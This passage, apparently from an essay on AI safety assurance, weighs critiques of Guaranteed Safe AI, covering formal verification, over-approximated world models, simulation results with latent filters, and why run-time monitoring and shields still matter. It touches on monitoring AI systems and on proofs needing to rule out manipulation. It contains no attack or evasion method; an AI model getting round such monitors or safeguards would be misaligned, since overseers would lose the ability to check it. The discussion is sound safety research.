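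*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post defending the proposal, names two main critiques: an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called "Formal Verification is Overrated". One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. A model that allows every imaginable outcome is an over-approximation, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. Another commenter asked how anyone would build an over-approximation of human psychology, which a proof would need if it had to rule out manipulation.

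Supporters replied to some of these points. When a critic wrote that supporters expected proofs of a 0% failure rate, Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the proposal asks for quantifiable risk, and that the specification itself may contain probabilities. This answers the charge of promising perfection, but supporters still need a world model that gets those probabilities right.

The later work on latent filters supports both sides on a small scale. Lutkus and colleagues knew the largest possible disturbance in their two-vehicle simulation, and a modest margin was enough for a proof. Wu and colleagues had to estimate the largest error of a learned model in their drone simulation, and the estimate was too large to leave any guarantee. Faster ways to find proofs would help with the verifier, but they would not make the drone's world model more accurate.

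The critic who doubted over-approximations also argued that monitoring an AI while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if its makers really had a guarantee. However, a guarantee that depends on a world model doesn't establish that the model is right, and monitoring can help check this. It can reveal that the dynamics model predicts badly, though not that the encoder has discarded a hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly notes that a planner that finds no violations in its world model may still be unsafe if the model leaves out the event that matters. The survey adds that a shield can prevent harm at run time while the defect that made it necessary goes undiagnosed.
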